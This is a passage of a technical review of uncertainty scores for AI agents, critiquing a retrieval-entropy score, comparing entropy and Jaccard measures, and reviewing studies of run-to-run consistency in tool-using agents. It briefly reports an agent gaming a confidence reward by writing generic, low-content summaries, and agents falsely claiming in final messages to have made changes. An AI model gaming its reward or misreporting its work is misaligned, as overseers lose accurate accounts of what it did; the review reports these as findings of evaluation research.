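The 0.84 for the internal database is doubtful. Before filtering, the agent made an average of 9.3 claims per summary, of which 7.2 were correct, and 7.2 / 9.3 is 0.77. Averaging each summary's ratio, rather than dividing the two averages, could give a different figure, but the trained agent's other correctness ratios all match simple division. If 0.77 is right, filtering improved accuracy on the internal database by 13 percentage points instead of 6.

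The drop in average u_ret on the internal database, from 0.65 to 0.42, is also hard to reconcile with a filter that only removes tasks. If the agent answered 70% of the tasks and those averaged 0.42, the rejected 30% would have to average 1.19 for the overall average to be 0.65, but u_ret can't exceed 0.97. The reported spreads are wide enough to explain the discrepancy, and the two averages may come from different runs, so they aren't a precise before-and-after comparison.

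Most of the increase in correct claims came from training. On the internal database, training raised the number of correct claims per summary from 0.9 to 7.2, and filtering raised it further to 8.4. The abstract highlights a rise from 3.0 to 8.4, but the 3.0 comes from a different agent, a standard SQL agent built on o4-mini that wrote one summary per task and did not estimate uncertainty. That comparison therefore combines the effects of a different model, training and filtering.

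The same applies to a test in which the agent used its summaries to predict how long patients would survive. Stoisser and colleagues measured the concordance index, the chance of correctly ordering two patients by survival time, where guessing would score 0.5. It rose from 0.32 before training to 0.63 afterwards. They say the untrained agent did worse than chance because it focused on the wrong features from the medical literature instead of interpreting the data. Training seems to have corrected this, but the test did not isolate the effect of u_ret.

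### Low uncertainty without high accuracy

Stoisser and colleagues compared five schedules for the confidence reward. Their results show that an uncertainty score can improve without the agent becoming much more accurate. In the table below, lower values of CoCoA and u_ret mean less uncertainty.

| Schedule | Weight of the confidence reward | Internal: share correct | Internal: CoCoA | Internal: u_ret | Public: share correct | Public: CoCoA | Public: u_ret |
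|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | none | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Fixed | 1/3 throughout | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Two-phase | 1/3 in the second half | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Stepwise | 2 at every tenth step | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Adaptive | up to 2, depending on the facts found | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

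The fixed schedule produced the lowest summary uncertainty, 0.13 and 0.14, but only 64% and 65% of the claims were correct. The adaptive schedule had higher uncertainty but was much more accurate. Compared with the untrained agent, the fixed schedule cut the CoCoA score on the internal database from 0.45 to 0.13, but the share of correct claims rose only from 60% to 64%.

A model rewarded for low perplexity can earn the reward by writing predictable text, such as safe and generic statements. Stoisser and colleagues found that the fixed schedule limited the agent's exploration of the database and led to shallow summaries. On the internal database, the summaries contained 4.5 claims on average, and only 30% of the claims were useful. The CoCoA score also became slightly worse at ranking summaries, with a PRR of 0.33 compared with 0.39 before training, although this difference could be noise.

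The adaptive schedule was designed to avoid this. It gives the confidence reward its full weight of 2 when the judge counts ten facts, and lowers the weight to 0.27 at six or fourteen. An agent that has found very little then gains almost nothing by sounding confident, and one that has found a lot has little reason to make its summary more generic. But dropping the confidence reward gave the worst accuracy in the table, 27% and 33%, with many invented claims. Rewarding confidence therefore seems to have helped in this experiment, although the schedule that reduced uncertainty most was not the best.

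The adaptive row gives results after filtering, and it is unclear whether the other rows do. As the rows stand, u_ret falls steadily as accuracy rises from one schedule to the next, so it seems to do better than CoCoA. But before filtering, the adaptive agent had a higher u_ret on the internal database than the stepwise agent (0.65 against 0.58), although it was more accurate (0.84 against 0.75). If the other rows are unfiltered, u_ret no longer falls steadily with accuracy, and the result for CoCoA becomes stronger. The unfiltered adaptive agent had a CoCoA score of 0.27, so among the four schedules that rewarded confidence on the internal database, the more accurate agents would also be the more uncertain ones.

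This is consistent with CoCoA's positive PRR, which compares different tasks for one agent. Within each agent, the more uncertain summaries tended to be less accurate. The schedules produce different agents, and a low average score is weak evidence of which agent is more reliable.

In another experiment, Stoisser and colleagues replaced perplexity in the reward with other signals, including "retrieval variance", which they do not define but which presumably measures how much the choice of tables varied. Retrieval variance showed no advantage over perplexity. Its useful-claim ratio was 0.76 against 0.78, its PRR was 0.39 against 0.47, and it took 2.1 times as much computation. Using CoCoA as the reward gave the highest PRR, 0.50, but the lowest useful-claim ratio, 0.72, and took 2.6 times as much computation as perplexity.

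### Two inconsistencies

The abstention rule does not match the published results for different thresholds. Since the agent declines to answer when the scores add up to more than 2κ, a higher κ should make it answer more tasks. Stoisser and colleagues report the opposite for the internal database:

| κ | Limit under the stated rule (2κ) | Reported coverage | Useful-claim ratio | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
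| 0.2 | 0.4 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 70% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 40% | 0.85 | 0.50 |

They also state in the text that a higher κ reduces coverage and improves precision, so a mistake in the table is unlikely to be the explanation. Before filtering, the average scores on this database were 0.65 for u_ret and 0.27 for CoCoA, which add up to 0.92. An agent with a limit of 0.4 could hardly answer 95% of its tasks when the average sum is more than twice that limit.

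One possible explanation is that the actual limit was 2(1 − κ), though this is only a guess. That would make the limit 1.6 at κ = 0.2 and 0.4 at κ = 0.8, which fits the direction of the results, and it would still be 1.0 at κ = 0.5. Anyone who implements the rule should check whether raising κ makes the agent more or less cautious, because κ = 0.8 would mean a lenient filter under the stated formula but a strict one according to the table.

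The second inconsistency is in how much the uncertainty scores improved. Stoisser and colleagues write in their discussion that the PRR "roughly doubles", but their results show much smaller increases. From the untrained agent to the trained and filtered one, the PRR of CoCoA rose by about a fifth, from 0.37 to 0.45 on the public database and from 0.39 to 0.47 on the internal one. The PRR of u_ret rose by 17% and 31%. Most of these increases are about as large as the reported spreads, so it is uncertain whether training and filtering improved the ranking at all. They did make the agent more accurate and its runs more alike, but both can happen without the scores getting better at picking out the bad summaries.

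### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of u_ret. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) cites u_ret as an example of using uncertainty to filter outputs, but its own system measures only the meaning of responses. A central agent gives subtasks to worker agents, samples each worker's response four more times, and asks for a new attempt if the samples disagree or are too vague.

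The results from Knowlton and colleagues suggest where a score over sources might be useful. Accuracy rose from 70% to 78% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning. It fell from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA and from 55% to 45% on MuSiQue, which both require the agent to combine facts from several documents. They conclude that uncertainty about meaning helps little when missing facts or poor retrieval cause a failure. u_ret targets retrieval, so HotpotQA and MuSiQue would be a natural test for it, although it would need to count documents instead of tables.

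A similarly named score in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) measures whether the part of a knowledge graph that a system retrieved supports its answer. u_ret measures only whether the runs chose the same tables, so Julka's score can't serve as a replication of it.

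## What the source-entropy formula does and does not register

The formula computes a separate entropy for each table and then averages the results. Both steps discard information, and the small worked cases below show how much. Their scores come from applying the formula to invented runs, not from an experiment.

### Complete disagreement can score lower than a split

Suppose five runs use one table each. If three use table A and two use table B, p̂ is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each table has an entropy of 0.971, so u_ret is 0.971. If the five runs use five different tables, they disagree more, but p̂ is 0.2 for each table and u_ret falls to 0.722.

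This happens because the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a run uses a given table, peaks when half the runs use the table. When only one run in five uses it, the formula counts the other four as agreeing not to. A 4–1 split between two tables also scores 0.722, so u_ret can't distinguish one dissenting run from five runs with nothing in common.

The problem gets worse with more runs. If every run uses a different table, u_ret is 0.469 for ten runs, 0.286 for twenty and 0.081 for a hundred, so a threshold chosen for five runs would be wrong for twenty.

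The average of 0.84 that Stoisser and colleagues measured before training is above the 0.722 for complete disagreement. In an average task, at least 47% of the candidate tables must therefore each have been used by two or three of the five runs, so the runs partially overlapped. The lower average after training could come from more agreement or more scatter, and u_ret alone can't distinguish the two. More agreement is the likelier explanation because the CoCoA score fell too.

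### Shared tables dilute the score

Suppose the runs still split 3–2 between A and B, but every run also queries a table of survival times. That table has an entropy of 0, and averaging it in lowers u_ret from 0.971 to 0.647. Four such tables would lower it to 0.324. In the earlier lung cancer example, leaving out the survival table would have raised the score from 0.60 to 0.80.

The lower score is reasonable if the shared tables contain most of the evidence, since the runs do agree more. It is misleading if the shared tables serve only to make the query work, as with a table that matches patient numbers to sample numbers. Whoever sets up the agent could list such tables in advance and leave them out of the calculation.

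Both problems come from dividing by the number of candidate tables. Without the division, greater disagreement scores higher: a 4–1 split scores 1.44 bits, a 3–2 split 1.94 and five different tables 3.61. Tables that every run uses don't affect the score. However, the sum has no fixed maximum and tends to grow when runs use more tables.

Statisticians have studied a very similar problem in feature selection, where a program chooses which variables to include in a model. They repeat the selection on resampled data and measure how much the chosen sets vary. *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022) describes requirements that Nogueira and colleagues set for such measures, including that stability should be at its maximum only when all the sets are identical. u_ret meets the equivalent requirement, since it is zero only when every run used the same tables,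 but its faults are at the high end of the scale.

### The formula doesn't show which tables go together

Suppose a database holds two studies. Tables A and B contain the gene activity and survival times from one study, and tables C and D contain the same for the other. Four runs might choose their tables in either of these ways:

- **Matched:** {A,B}, {A,B}, {C,D}, {C,D}
- **Mixed:** {A,C}, {A,D}, {B,C}, {B,D}

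All of the matched runs, and none of the mixed runs, have gene activity and survival times for the same patients. Two mixed runs combine tables from different studies, one has no survival times, and one has no gene activity. But in both sets of runs, each table is used by half the runs, so every table has an entropy of 1 and u_ret is 1.

### Three other ways to measure disagreement

**Set entropy** treats each run's whole set of tables as one outcome and applies Shannon's formula to the share of runs that used each exact set. The matched runs have two distinct sets and a set entropy of 1 bit. The mixed runs have four distinct sets and a set entropy of 2 bits. Set entropy can't exceed the undivided sum of the table entropies, which is 4 bits in both cases, and it would equal that sum only if the agent chose each table independently of the others.

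**Single-choice entropy** is the ordinary entropy over categories. It applies when each run makes exactly one choice, and then it equals the set entropy.

**Jaccard disagreement** compares the runs in pairs. The Jaccard overlap of two sets is the number of sources they share divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The disagreement is 1 minus the average overlap across all pairs of runs. Among the matched runs, two of the six pairs are identical and four have nothing in common, which gives 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Among the mixed runs, four pairs share one table out of three and two pairs share none, which gives 0.78.

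| Runs | u_ret | Set entropy (bits) | Single-choice entropy (bits) | Jaccard disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs, 4–1 split | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.40 |
| Five runs, 3–2 split | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.60 |
| Five runs, all different | 0.722 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1 |
| Ten runs, all different | 0.469 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 1 |
| Twenty runs, all different | 0.286 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 1 |
| 3–2 split plus one shared table | 0.647 | 0.971 | – | 0.40 |
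| 3–2 split plus four shared tables | 0.324 | 0.971 | – | 0.20 |
| Five runs with nine shared tables, each adding a different tenth | 0.258 | 2.32 | – | 0.18 |
| Four runs, matched | 1 | 1 | – | 0.67 |
| Four runs, mixed | 1 | 2 | – | 0.78 |

For five runs that use one table each, all three alternatives rank the 4–1 split lowest and complete disagreement highest, but they differ once a run uses several tables.

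Single-choice entropy suits a decision with one outcome, such as which database to open first. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an agent that picks one tool at each step from a library of 1,000. Pooling the table uses from all the runs and taking the entropy of the mixture doesn't measure disagreement, because five runs that each used the same four tables would score 2 bits even though they agree perfectly.

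Set entropy is best when runs use a few tables each and the combination matters, as with the two studies. But it ignores partial overlap, so five runs that share nine tables and differ only in the tenth get the same 2.32 bits as five runs that share nothing. Its maximum also rises with the number of runs, K, though dividing by log₂ K rescales the entropy to between 0 and 1.

Jaccard disagreement is the better choice for long lists of sources. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The reports cited a median of 79 web addresses, and the median overlap between two reports was just over 0.01, so Jaccard disagreement is about 0.99. Set entropy would be at its maximum of 3.32 bits, but it would have the same value if the reports had differed by only one address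 each. u_ret would be only about 0.5, because nearly every address appeared in just one or two of the ten reports. These reports would therefore look much more consistent on u_ret than five runs split 3–2 between two tables.

Jaccard overlap is low whenever one run uses many more sources than another, even if the larger set includes all of the smaller one. If one run uses three tables and another uses those three and nine more, the overlap is 0.25. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, therefore also reports containment, which divides the number of shared sources by the size of the smaller set and would be 1 here.

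The other weakness is that some overlap happens by chance. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses a consistency index to correct for this in feature selection. For two sets of k items each, drawn from d available items and sharing r of them, the index is (rd − k²) / (k(d − k)). It is 0 when the overlap is what random choice would produce on average. If two runs use three tables each and share one, their Jaccard overlap is 0.2 whatever the size of the database. The index is 0.29 if 45 tables are available, but −0.33 if there are only six, because random picks would then share 1.5 tables on average.

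Despite its faults, u_ret has one practical advantage, because the individual table entropies show which sources the runs disagree about. Printing these entropies next to the result may be more useful than averaging them.

### Entropy from a few runs is usually too low

The set entropies above are "plug-in" estimates, which treat the observed shares as the true probabilities. They tend to be too low, as in the earlier example with three runs, because a small sample misses some rarer outcomes. *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) traces this finding to Miller in 1955. Set entropy is especially prone to this underestimation because there are so many possible sets. Five runs can't yield more than 2.32 bits, even if a hundred sets are equally likely and the true entropy is 6.64 bits.

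A standard correction, by the statisticians Chao and Shen, comes from ecology, where a survey of a forest also misses rare species. It has three steps:

1. Count the outcomes that occurred exactly once, f₁, and estimate the coverage as Ĉ = 1 − f₁/K. This estimates the chance that the next run will repeat an outcome already seen.
2. Multiply each observed share by Ĉ, which leaves some probability for outcomes that no run produced.
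3. Divide each outcome's term in the entropy by the chance that K runs would have included that outcome at all. This gives more weight to rare outcomes, which stand in for the ones the sample missed.

Together, these give

Ĥ = −Σ Ĉp̂ log(Ĉp̂) / [1 − (1 − Ĉp̂)^K]

Suppose ten runs produce four different sets of tables, with counts of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Two of the sets occurred only once, so the estimated coverage is 0.8. The correction raises the entropy from 1.69 to 2.09 bits.

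McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this on the meanings of answers. They treated the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and estimated it from ten. For Llama 3.1 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.68 for the plug-in estimate, 1.06 with the Chao–Shen correction, and 0.80 with their own variant, which estimates the number of unseen meanings differently. For detecting wrong answers, though, a simple estimate of how many different meanings the model could produce worked about as well as more elaborate scores. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on sets of sources.

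The correction helps least when the runs all agree or all differ, and both cases are common with only five runs. If all the runs agree, the corrected entropy is still zero. If they all differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined, as McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA*. They propose an estimator that remains defined in that case, but they also point out that no estimator is unbiased in general and that those with little bias can vary widely from sample to sample.

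u_ret is a more complicated case because it can err in either direction. If an agent uses a table in half of its runs, the true entropy for that table is 1, but five runs give an average of 0.86 when the table appears at all. Rarely used tables have the opposite error. If an agent picked one of 45 tables at random in each run, five runs would choose five different tables about 79% of the time and score 0.722. With a very large number of runs, the score would settle near 0.15. The Chao–Shen correction wasn't designed for this, so the safest approach is to compare u_ret only between tasks with the same number of runs.

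Jaccard disagreement doesn't have this bias. If the runs are independent, its expected value is the same for two runs as for twenty, and extra runs only make it less noisy.

Reading the probabilities from the model itself also avoids sampling error for a single choice. Wei and colleagues did this in a search procedure that retried failed plans at their most uncertain steps. With Qwen2.5-7B, the procedure completed 67.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.3% when it estimated the entropy from ten samples. Reading the probabilities directly isn't practical for a whole set of sources, because the probability of each set depends on every search result the agent might see.

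### What counts as one source

All of these scores also depend on what counts as a source. The three Harwick runs relied on three different Wikipedia pages. If each page counts as a source, every page has a p̂ of 1/3 and u_ret is 0.918. If each website counts as a source, all three runs used the same one and u_ret is 0.

Tannenbaum, of the citation-monitoring company Aiso Boost, gave 15 commercial prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity and compared what they cited. The average overlap was 0.0079 for exact web addresses and 0.0265 for websites, more than three times as high. These figures compare different products, so they don't measure how much repeated runs of one agent would differ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) did compare repeated runs, by website, and found typical overlaps of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. The units,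 prompts and systems all differ from those in Pykälä and Kaski's test, so these overlaps don't show that the three systems are thirty or more times as consistent as the one Pykälä and Kaski tested.

A broad unit can hide real disagreement, because two runs may query the same table but read different columns, or open the page about Harwick but read sentences about different ferries. A narrow unit can also create false disagreement. If two newspapers print the same agency report, runs that cite different newspapers have used the same evidence but share no web address. For the Harwick question, a passage is probably the best unit, because the town page may mention both closures. For a question answered by joining tables, the table is a reasonable choice.

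Duplicate sources need to be merged before counting. Pykälä and Kaski followed each redirect to its final address, but they warn that one source may still have several addresses and that different pages may support the same claim. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the parameters at the end of each address. This works for tracking codes, but on some sites the parameter identifies the document, so removing it would merge unrelated pages. Neither method detects mirrors, which are copies of a page on other websites. Finding them requires comparing the text. Sources can also be interchangeable without being copies. In *Ask Again* (2026), ChatGPT's answer lists were nearly as similar when two runs cited different websites (0.774) as when they cited the same ones (0.819).

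### Opening a source and relying on it

Stoisser and colleagues count every table an agent touched, whether or not it affected the summary. This can make u_ret too high. Suppose five runs all open the official record of the Harwick ferry, which supplies the answer, and each also opens a different irrelevant page. Then u_ret is 0.60 if we count every opened page, but 0 if we count only the official record. Counting everything opened can also make u_ret too low. If every run opens the same ten search results, but three runs take the year from one page and two take it from another, u_ret is 0 for the opened pages and 0.971 for the pages the runs relied on.

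Agents open many more sources than they cite. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), a search agent based on GPT-5.4 retrieved a median of 12 documents per question and cited six. Logs may also be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found that GPT-4o's search logs listed almost exactly the pages it cited, and they suspect that OpenAI removed the rest. A score based on such a log would measure disagreement between citations, even if it were labelled "pages visited".

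Citations are a convenient but imperfect measure of which sources a model relied on. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model that already knows an answer can write it and then cite a passage that fits, so the citation is correct even though the model didn't use the passage. Uncited sources can also affect the answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) studied an agent that moves through a graph of linked entities. The agent visited an average of 11.9 entities per question and cited 1.9, and its accuracy fell when it had access only to those it had cited.

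A more direct test is to remove one source at a time and see whether the output changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) reports this test for a HotpotQA question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. The answer was right and cited exactly the expected pages. Yet removing one of the cited pages had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited pages changed the answer or its citations. This is only one question, and a change in the citations doesn't necessarily mean the page had supplied evidence. The test would also require 60 more generations per task for five runs with 12 documents each.

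*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) uses a proxy that is easier to compute. It scores each cited page by how often and how early the answer refers to it, how many paragraphs it appears in, and how closely the wording matches. This can separate a central source from a passing mention, but a page added after the answer was written could still score highly if its wording happens to match. For most agents, the practical option is to log opened and cited sources separately and calculate disagreement for each. If the runs open different pages but cite the same one, the variation probably came from the search. If they open the same pages but cite different ones, how they chose among those pages is worth checking.

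## Disagreement over tools and the order of actions

Comparing sources suits an agent that reads and then answers, but an agent that changes bookings or sends emails can open the same records in every run and act on them differently. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore compare the actions across runs and use how closely they match to estimate whether a particular run succeeded.

### Five ways to compare runs

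Suppose a customer has flights booked for Friday and Sunday and asks an airline's agent to cancel the Friday one. Run 1 is the reference run, and runs 2 and 3 are repeats.

| Run | Actions in order | Flight cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | message, look up, cancel, message | Friday |
| 2 | message, look up, cancel, message | Sunday |
| 3 | look up, message, cancel, look up, message | Friday |

Run 2 takes the same steps as run 1 but cancels the wrong flight. Run 3 gets the right result with different steps, checking the booking again after cancelling it.

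Four of the measures use only the type of each action, which is either the tool the agent called or a message to the customer. Each compares the reference run with one repeat at a time and averages the results.

- **First-action consistency** is 1 if both runs start with the same type of action and 0 if they don't.
- **Action-set consistency** is the Jaccard overlap of the two sets of action types. Order and repetition make no difference.
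- **Action-distribution consistency** compares how often each type occurs. It equals 1 − JSD(q₁, q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of each type in the two runs and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate the divergence, average the two distributions, take the entropy of that average in bits, and subtract the mean of the two separate entropies.
- **Action-edit consistency** also depends on order. It equals 1 − ED / max(T₁, T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of actions in the runs and ED is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other.

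The fifth measure, the trajectory equivalence rate, is the share of repeats that a second language model judges to have reached the same outcome as the reference run. For each repeat, the judging model receives the transcripts of both runs, including the arguments of each tool call.

| Measure | Run 1 vs run 2 | Run 1 vs run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-action consistency | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
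| Action-set consistency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action-distribution consistency | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Action-edit consistency | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Trajectory equivalence (with a correct judge) | 1 for the same outcome: 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Turning run 1's sequence into run 3's takes three edits, and the longer run has five actions, so action-edit consistency is 1 − 3/5 = 0.40.

All four action-type measures give run 2 a perfect match because they leave out the arguments, so cancelling Friday's flight counts as the same action as cancelling Sunday's. The first two Harwick runs also match perfectly, since each consists of one search and an answer, even though one searched for the ferry and the other for the bridge. That agent had only three types of action, which leaves little room for disagreement. Action types should be more informative for an agent with many specialized tools, where the choice of tool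 determines more of what happens.

### How well the measures predict success

Bouchard and Chauhan tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b, GPT-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3. They used 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a benchmark for calling software functions, and three domains of τ²-bench: airline (50 tasks), retail (114) and telecom (114). For each task, they compared a greedy reference run, at temperature 0, with three repeats at temperature 0.7. The success rate of the reference runs ranged from 5% to 80% across the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

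The comparison included three other kinds of score. For self-assessment, the model read its own transcript and estimated whether it had succeeded. Token-probability scores measured the probability the model had assigned to the text of its actions. The last score used a small language model to estimate the probability that the runs' closing messages contradicted each other.

| Kind of score | Scores tested | Extra work per task | Mean of the best AUROC in each combination | Highest AUROC |
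|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action types | 4 | 3 runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 1 model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Judged outcome | 1 | 3 runs, 3 judge calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Token probabilities | 12 | none | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Final message | 1 | 3 runs, 6 small-model comparisons | 0.603 | 0.832 |

The means are biased upward for any family with several scores, because they use the best score in each combination. Someone deploying an agent would have to choose a score beforehand. The typical 95% interval extends 0.10 either side of the AUROC, or 0.17 in the eight combinations with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. If every score were no better than chance and the errors were independent, the best of four would average about 0.57 and the best of twelve about 0.61. The real scores overlap, so the effect is probably smaller, but 0.628 is still weak evidence for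 token probabilities. The judged outcome had only one score, so this selection did not raise its 0.686, which may be at least as good a result as the 0.705 for action types.

Self-assessment did about as well as either, and it needed only one extra model call instead of three extra runs. On average, then, these results give little reason to use repeated runs.

Individual scores differ widely from the averages. The judged score reached 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but fell to 0.342 for GPT-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where only 11% of the greedy runs succeeded and the judge was mostly comparing failed runs. With gpt-oss-20b on BFCL-v4, first-action consistency scored 0.714 and action-set consistency 0.685, but action-distribution and action-edit consistency scored 0.31 and 0.29. On those two measures, the runs were less alike on tasks the model solved than on tasks it failed. The model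 solved only ten of the 200 tasks, so these figures are imprecise.

First-action consistency was close to chance on τ²-bench, with an average AUROC of 0.54, because the agent almost always began by writing to the customer. Comparing final messages was also unreliable. Its AUROC was 0.832 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but at or below chance for several models on telecom tasks. The agent may claim in its final message that it made a change when it didn't, so the messages can agree across runs even when the outcomes differ.

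The AUROC of token-probability scores depended heavily on how Bouchard and Chauhan combined the turns of a run. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, averaging the probability of each turn's action gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228. Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 were below 0.5, although only 21 had intervals entirely below it. A score with an AUROC reliably below 0.5 is informative, but only to someone who knows to reverse it.

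Agreement between runs looked most useful on the airline tasks. For each model, the table shows the best self-assessment score and the best of the six consistency scores. The last column ranks the greedy runs by their number of tool calls, treating fewer calls as a sign of success, and uses no repeated runs.

| Model | Best self-assessment | Best consistency score | Difference (95% interval) | Number of tool calls |
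|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.550 | 0.647 (judged) | 0.096 (−0.142 to 0.335) | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.703 | 0.819 (action set) | 0.116 (−0.059 to 0.293) | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.400 | 0.581 (judged) | 0.181 (−0.035 to 0.400) | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.430 | 0.868 (judged) | 0.438 (0.244 to 0.614) | 0.69 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.659 | 0.742 (action edit) | 0.083 (−0.181 to 0.362) | 0.76 |

Consistency did better than self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clearly above zero only for Qwen3.5-9B. The tool-call count was harder to beat than self-assessment. It did better than the best consistency score for three of the five models, and its average of 0.73 equaled the average for consistency. MiniMax-M3, for example, averaged 4.8 tool calls in successful runs and 11.7 in failed ones.

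Across all 15 combinations on τ²-bench, the judged score averaged 0.68, against 0.66 for the number of turns and 0.63 for the number of tool calls. This is a small advantage for a score that needs three extra runs. Bouchard and Chauhan did not combine run length with agreement, so it is unclear whether agreement adds information that length lacks. Run length is therefore a baseline worth including in any test of a disagreement score.

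### The judge's accuracy

The judged score depends on Gemini Flash-Lite, a model that could make mistakes. Its input did not include the hidden task instructions or the benchmark's verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan checked its decisions against the final state of the database for 1,365 pairs of airline and retail runs. When the model judged two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it identified 93% of the pairs that were equivalent. Replacing it with a larger model changed the airline AUROCs by at most 0.062.

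This is reassuring, but the database check covers only pairs in which at least one run reached the correct state. Pairs in which both runs failed made up 46% of judged pairs on τ²-bench, and the judge's accuracy on those is unknown. The check also doesn't cover what the agent told the customer.

The results might have depended on how the agents called tools. In the main experiment, the agents wrote each call as ordinary text so the researchers could read the token probabilities. With GPT-4o-mini on retail tasks, switching to the provider's built-in tool calling hardly changed the AUROC of the judged score (0.761 against 0.759) or of action-edit consistency (0.681 against 0.678). The researchers did not repeat this test with other models.

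### Separating tool order from arguments

In the flight example, comparing action types misses the most important difference between the runs. Yagubyan measures disagreement over tools and over arguments separately, and compares every pair of runs instead of choosing a reference.

Tool-sequence similarity uses the same edit formula as action-edit consistency, but compares only tool calls, not messages. Runs 1 and 2 each look up a booking and cancel it, while run 3 makes the same two calls and one more. The three pairs of runs score 1, 0.67 and 0.67, for an average of 0.78.

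Argument consistency detects the wrong cancellation. It compares calls at the same position by the Jaccard overlap of their arguments. If the booking is the only argument, runs 1 and 3 match at both positions they share, and run 2 matches neither of them at any position. Two of the six comparisons match, so argument consistency is 0.33.

The divergence point is the first position where two runs differ. For runs 1 and 3, it is the third call, which only run 3 makes.

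In the ten runs of each office task, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 across the six models, and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Agents were therefore more likely to repeat their choice of tools than the details they entered. Part of the gap is an artifact, because argument consistency also falls when two runs call different tools at the same position, and one extra call near the start of a run shifts every later call by one position. Yagubyan acknowledges that the measure mixes the two kinds of disagreement.

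GPT-4.1-mini had the highest tool-sequence similarity, at 0.92, and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, at 0.71. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52 and tool-sequence similarity from 0.89 to 0.79. As with entropy over answers, some of this variation may arise because the request has several reasonable interpretations.

Similarity in tool order between runs also predicted success. Yagubyan divided the combinations of model and task into two groups by tool-sequence similarity. In the more consistent group, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the less consistent one. The correlation with correctness was 0.32 for tool-sequence similarity and 0.12 for argument consistency, and only the first correlation was statistically significant.

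Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign, but the data don't establish this. The reported p-values imply that the correlations used about 75 of the 114 combinations. With a sample of that size, the measured correlation of 0.12 for arguments is compatible with a true value anywhere between −0.11 and 0.34, a range that includes the 0.32 measured for tool order.

The grading also favored tool order as a signal of uncertainty. A run counted as correct only if it called all the required tools, so an agent that skipped one in some runs was both less consistent and less often correct. For arguments, the grading accepted anything that fit a loose pattern, such as an email body that mentioned "3pm". Loose matching makes sense for the wording of an email, where most differences are harmless, but it is less suitable for the number of a flight to cancel.

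About 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, and Yagubyan suggests checking only the first two calls of each new run against a reference sequence. However, the easy tasks took an average of 1.9 calls and the hard ones 3.0, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence about where runs diverge for agents that take dozens of steps. The experiment related average consistency over ten runs to average correctness, but did not test whether a departure from the reference sequence predicts that a particular run will fail.

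### Voting on a single step

Wei and colleagues measure disagreement at each step and use it to decide where to look for a better plan. Their agent gets a fixed plan in words and has to choose a tool for each step from its library of online-shopping tools. Their method, entropy-guided branching, works as follows:

1. At each step, sample the next tool call ten times and count the votes for each tool.
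2. Calculate the entropy of the votes. Execute a call to the most popular tool and move to the next step.
3. If the final result is wrong, return to the step with the highest entropy, try a tool that received fewer votes, and redo the steps after it.
4. If that fails too, try other alternatives, working down from the most uncertain step, until the task succeeds or the budget runs out.

If six votes go to one tool, three to another and one to a third, the entropy is 0.90. Each vote records only the tool's name, so ten calls to the same tool have an entropy of 0 even if their arguments all differ. Like next-action resampling, the vote also does not detect mistakes made at earlier steps.

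Wei and colleagues compared the entropy with how often the agent's first choice differed from the tool in the reference plan. For this test, they used Qwen2.5-7B and calculated the entropy from the model's probabilities instead of from votes.

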